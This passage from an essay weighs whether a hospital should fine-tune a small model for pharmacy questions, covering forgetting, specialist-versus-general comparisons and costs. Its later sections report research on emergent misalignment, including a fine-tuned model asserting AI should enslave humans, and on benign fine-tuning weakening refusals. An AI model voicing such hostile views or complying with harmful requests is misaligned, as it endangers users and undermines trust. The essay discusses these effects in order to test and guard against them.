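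Still, the method answers much of the first step of the objection. The program matches the tenant's whole question to a type of case, and the instruction for that type can include "if two people rent the flat, check who signed". The person who wrote the instruction has already identified joint tenancies as a possible issue, so the small model doesn't have to identify them.

Another option is to put the rules of the field in a knowledge graph, a set of facts linked by named relations. Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, using puzzles that describe a family and ask how two of its members are related. The language model listed the relationships it found in the story, and a separate network trained on kinship puzzles used that list to suggest an answer.

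The suggestions raised accuracy from 7.5% to 12.6% for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 16.1% to 20.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 13.5% to 19.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The separate network scored 60.7% with the true relationships, but only 24.9% with those a language model had extracted. Even when the researchers added the correct answer to the story as a hint, the three models gave that answer only 34 to 63% of the time.

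Kinship is far simpler than pharmacology, so these results are discouraging for graphs that a small model builds itself. A graph that pharmacists build by hand would avoid many of the extraction errors, but the model would still have to identify the patient's medicines and conditions correctly before using it.

The remaining reply is to keep the field's core concepts in the weights and supply only the specific facts in the context. Karpathy's proposal for a cognitive core allows for some basic knowledge, and Buskila's comparison suggests that a hospital can get such a core by starting from a medical model.

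### The amended premise

Premise 6 is false if it means that a general reasoner can work in any field by looking everything up. A weaker version survives:

Reasoning habits can work without a field's particular facts in the model's weights, as long as the model has learned the field's basic concepts. Either the model or the people who prepared its documents and instructions must also be able to identify which facts a case requires.

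The pharmacy model can therefore take maximum doses from the table, but it must have learned what an interaction is and that "water tablets" are diuretics. It also needs to check kidney function even when the question doesn't mention kidneys. The hospital can train the model to make that check as a domain procedure or write the instruction into every prompt.

Nobody has established how large the core must be, but a hospital can test whether its model has enough. It should collect cases in which the question doesn't name the deciding fact, and run each one twice, first with the right passages supplied and then with the model searching for them itself. If the model fails even with the right passages, it probably lacks concepts or reasoning skill, and the hospital should try a medical model or a larger one. If it fails only when searching, the hospital should improve its checklists and the links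 between its documents before training anything.

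## What a narrow specialist loses

Even if all six premises hold, the hospital might regret the model it gets. Fine-tuning can damage the model's abilities outside the field, and a general model without fine-tuning may do the pharmacists' work better or for less money.

### Ten points of arithmetic

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, deliberately traded general ability for skill at one task. They reasoned that a small model has limited capacity and would do better at a task if training concentrated that capacity on it. They had a large OpenAI model write solutions to about 7,000 school-level word problems, kept 130,000 correct solutions, and fine-tuned Google's Flan-T5 models on them. They measured general ability with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and asked for answers both with and without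 written reasoning.

| Flan-T5 model | Word problems (GSM8K) | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% → 13.4% | 24.2% → 3.1% | 25.9% → 0.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.3% → 6.5% | 30.9% → 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 39.9% → 3.2% | 35.8% → 0.0% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% → 27.1% | 47.4% → 19.6% | 41.8% → 0.0% |

The three smaller models gained 10 to 17 points on average across four sets of word problems, three of which were not in the training data. The largest model gained about 5 points.

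The scores of zero probably exaggerate how much reasoning ability the models lost. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed would score well above zero. The scores with reasoning also collapsed as soon as training began, while the answer-only scores fell gradually. The models had most likely stopped giving answers in a usable form. That would still be a problem for users, but it is easier to fix than a real loss of reasoning ability.

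### Why a model's own answers do less damage

More recent experiments used better models and compared SFT with RL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average change on several others, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

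| Model and trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
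| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and offers an explanation. A task usually has many correct answers. RL can reinforce only answers the model itself produces, so the model tends to settle on a solution close to its old behaviour. SFT trains the model to match answers from another source, however different they are from its own.

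They measured the distance between the old and new models with the KL divergence, averaged over questions from the new task:

distance = Σ *p*(old) × ln(*p*(old) / *p*(new))

The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the original model words a correct answer one way with probability 0.5 and another way with probability 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. RL might raise the probabilities of both correct wordings in proportion, to 0.80 and 0.16. SFT on examples that all use the second wording might change them to 0.02 and 0.94. Both new models are right 96% of the time, but the distance is 0.6 for the RL model and 2.3 for the SFT model.

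This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the correct labels closest to the image model's original behaviour and used those for SFT, the model forgot even less than with RL. So the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that the distance did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, but they agree that the choice of answers matters. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of training answers before each pass, but one set written before training began was not enough.

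### How much depends on the settings

Most recently, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenged this account in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that aggressive training settings caused much of the forgetting, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When they repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama trained on general knowledge, with gentler settings, SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a gentler run scored 1.0 point lower on the new skill than a more aggressive run, but 9.3 points higher on general ability.

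The third task Joshi and colleagues studied in detail, questions from the American bar exam, was harder to learn without losing other abilities. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 23.3 points on the questions but lost 9.9 elsewhere. When they limited the loss to 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. A newer method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gained 18.5 points within the same limit. In this method, the model writes its own answer, then learns from the probabilities supplied by a copy of itself that can see the example answer.

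Joshi and colleagues have shown that SFT need not be destructive, but they have not shown that it matches RL in general. *RL's Razor* compared the best results from dozens of settings for each method, and RL still did better. The bar exam result is the most relevant to a hospital, since it wants to train on professional questions.

Most of the loss came in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal. Multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so a builder who tests only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of the damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained seven models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures that were about half legal or medical material. After legal training, the largest Qwen model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following rose slightly,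 but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%, enough for a housing authority whose tenants write in several languages to notice.

Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgot. But they used the same training settings for every model, so Joshi and colleagues' objection applies to them too. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, larger models forgot less, and models with longer pretraining forgot more, apparently because they had less spare capacity. Those models were tiny, but if the second finding holds for today's small models, their very long pretraining would make them forget more.

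### Training a specialist again

A hospital may not be able to avoid all this by starting from an existing specialist and adding a little cheap RL. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) tried low-cost RL on five models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each run used one graphics card for at most 24 hours and cost about $7. With large adapters, two general models improved on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while two models that already had heavy mathematical training collapsed. They conclude that it is better to train generalists than to refine experts.

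The experiment's results only partly support this. DeepScaleR, which already had extensive RL training in mathematics, improved the most. Its score on a 2024 competition rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, though some of that gain may come from learning to finish within a tight length limit. The two general models did not improve on competition problems. The specialists collapsed only with large adapters, and smaller ones left their performance roughly unchanged. The experiment does show that a few hundred noisy updates can ruin a good specialist, so a builder should keep the original model and test at intervals during training.

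### Specialists against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. The medical models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their developers had made them by continuing the general models' pretraining on medical text. All the models answered medical exam questions after seeing three worked examples. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were statistical ties.

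Earlier studies reported clear gains, but many compared models of different designs or used the same prompt for every model. Jeong and colleagues chose, for each model, the best of up to 110 combinations of prompt format and examples. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that consistently beat its base model, and both did fairly badly.

MedGemma, the medical model that Buskila tested, has since done better, at least at the small size. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version beat its base in most medical specialties, but that the 27-billion-parameter version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. This may be because the larger general model already knows most of what medical training would add. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests models on long patient dialogues spread over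 several hospital admissions, and reports that the medical models did not consistently beat the strongest general ones. MedGemma-27B scored best overall among the specialised models, mainly because it was good at declining to answer, but it was weak at connecting evidence from different admissions.

Fine-tuning can be worthwhile even when accuracy stays the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models fine-tuned to reason in Greek were no more accurate than their base by any margin larger than the noise between training runs. But they wrote only 268 to 294 words per correct answer, compared with 1,352 for the base. (Counted in tokens, which is how providers charge, the saving shrinks or even reverses for some models.)

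### Specialists against leading general models

How well a fine-tuned small model does against a large general model depends heavily on the task and on which large model it is compared with. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared several ways of recognising posts from an anxiety forum among posts from other mental-health forums. It scored them by F1, which combines how many of the anxiety posts a model finds with how often it is right when it flags one. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. A much older kind of model, with only 110 million parameters and some training on mental-health text, scored higher than the fine-tuned Qwen, at 0.831.

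About 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted such words, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only to 0.720. The specialist had apparently learned to look for the word. It would therefore do worst with the people an early-warning system is meant to help, those who have not yet named their condition.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched leading models at checking call transcripts. One task was to pass or fail the outcome recorded for each call. The model passed all 53 test cases, so it scored 90.6% without catching any of the five that should have failed.

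That study's costs are more informative. The hardware cost $134 a day for 10,000 transcripts, or about 1.3 cents per transcript. The reported saving implies that GPT-4o cost about 2.5 cents per transcript. At half the volume, the specialist would have cost about 2.7 cents per transcript, slightly more than GPT-4o, which illustrates Couch's point about idle hardware.

A small model can save very little money at low volumes. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 diagnostic cases a year at $72 with a 7-billion-parameter medical model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls the difference "material", but a saving of $38 or $56 a year would hardly pay for an hour of a doctor's time.

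The strongest competitors to a narrow specialist are cheap general models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.8% of medical questions correctly, 1.5 points below the best model tested, at a seventh of that model's price. It cost $0.32 per thousand correct answers, compared with $3.29 for GPT-5.6 Luna. At that rate, the hospital's 3,000 questions a week would cost less than $50 a year, plus the cost of processing any retrieved passages. RARE's small specialist did worse on medical exams with documents than DeepSeek-R1 did without them.

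### Where specialists earn their keep

Specialists clearly win on some tasks, mostly ones with short, fixed answers. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters rivalled leading general models at identifying how two things named in a sentence are related, though the general models had only a prompt and no training examples. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by chip designers with an obvious stake in small models, cites an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained to pick the right tool from a library of more than 10,000 and beat a general model 50 times its size.

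Consistent formatting is an advantage in this kind of work. The call-transcript model always produced valid structured output, while general models without fine-tuning did so 85 to 95% of the time. In Huynh and Pham's test, Claude Sonnet 5 never gave an unusable label, but GPT-5.6 Luna did for 15% of the posts, which is a serious fault if another program has to read the answers.

A small local model can also answer without a network connection. Privacy remains the strongest reason to have one if patient records cannot leave the building. But *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* notes that even when the model runs locally, data can still leak through logs, unprotected disks and software that reports back to its maker.

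So the hospital has a good case for a specialist if it has many thousands of similar tasks a day, or if the law rules out the alternatives. The pharmacists' 3,000 varied questions a week justify one only for the legal reason.

### Bad behaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that never appeared in the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect called emergent misalignment, which the researchers first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, asserting, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no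 such answers.

The effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter more than the code itself. The 20% rate comes from eight questions the researchers had selected, and the rate was 6% on a broader set fixed in advance.

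A hospital could easily train its model on bad advice by accident. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recklessly extreme sports tips led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

Small models seem less prone to the effect but not immune. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the effect was nearly absent in weaker models but appeared in about half of GPT-4.1's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models on insecure code and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But with bad advice, experiments that Betley and colleagues cite found misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Another study, which used subtly harmful medical advice, found a misalignment rate of about 42% in a 32-billion-parameter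 Qwen model and 0 to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the task first and became misaligned later, so stopping early avoided the problem and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Betley and colleagues saw task performance and misalignment develop together in a 32-billion-parameter model, and doubt that stopping early is enough. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied retraining misaligned models on good answers in *An Emergent Mirage*, and found that most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

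### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary public datasets. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original models did. For example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it began its reply with "Plan the heist".

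The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. General instruction data weakened refusals in most models, whereas medical exam questions and mathematical word problems mostly did not. This suggests that a pharmacy model trained only on pharmacy questions is less likely to have weakened refusals than one also trained on general conversation, which a hospital might add to protect the model's other abilities.

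In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went on refusing harmful requests after training on word problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same problems substantially weakened the model's safety. Differences in the training settings may explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part, since repeated runs on the same data differed in harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

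Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal state. After fine-tuning, the classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. The difference between the two faded only at the point where the model begins its answer. The fine-tuned models had kept the distinction but were acting on it less, which suggests that a builder should try to restore the refusals rather than reteach the model what is harmful.

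### What to test before using one

Joshi and colleagues could not tell from the training loss or the size of the weight changes that a run was doing damage, so the hospital has to test for it. Four checks would have revealed most of the failures above.

| Check | What to run before and after training | Reason to reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | A knowledge test, a mathematics test and some written tasks, in every language the staff use | A larger drop than the hospital agreed to accept beforehand, such as 2 points |
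| Questions outside the domain | Questions that resemble the training tasks but need another procedure, and some that the model should pass to a person | It applies the trained procedure to everything |
| Safety behaviour | Harmful requests, harmless ones that sound alarming, and open questions unrelated to pharmacy | More harmful answers or more needless refusals than before |
| Changed facts | Real cases with altered doses in the supplied table, and cases with the giveaway words removed | It answers with the old dose, or fails without the keyword |

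The first check can use just a few tests. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings with three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests) as with their full set of nine.

The safety questions should use the same template as the pharmacists' real ones. Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when the required format resembled the training data, so a test in ordinary conversation could miss the problem. Because repeated training runs vary so much, the hospital also has to test the exact model it will install and repeat the tests whenever it retrains.

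The team should also run every test on the base model without fine-tuning, giving it the same documents and the best prompt they can write. If the rules on patient data allow, they should also test a cheap general model, using invented patients. If the specialist beats neither model, its only advantage is privacy or price.

Finally, the tests need enough of the cases that matter. Five failing calls out of 53 were too few to make a useless check look bad. Rare dangerous errors need even more cases. If a model makes none in *n* independent test questions, the true error rate *p* could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the solution of

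(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly *p* = 3/*n*

A model that makes a dangerous error in one answer out of a hundred can still get a perfect score on 300 realistic questions. At 3,000 questions a week, it would give about 30 dangerous answers.
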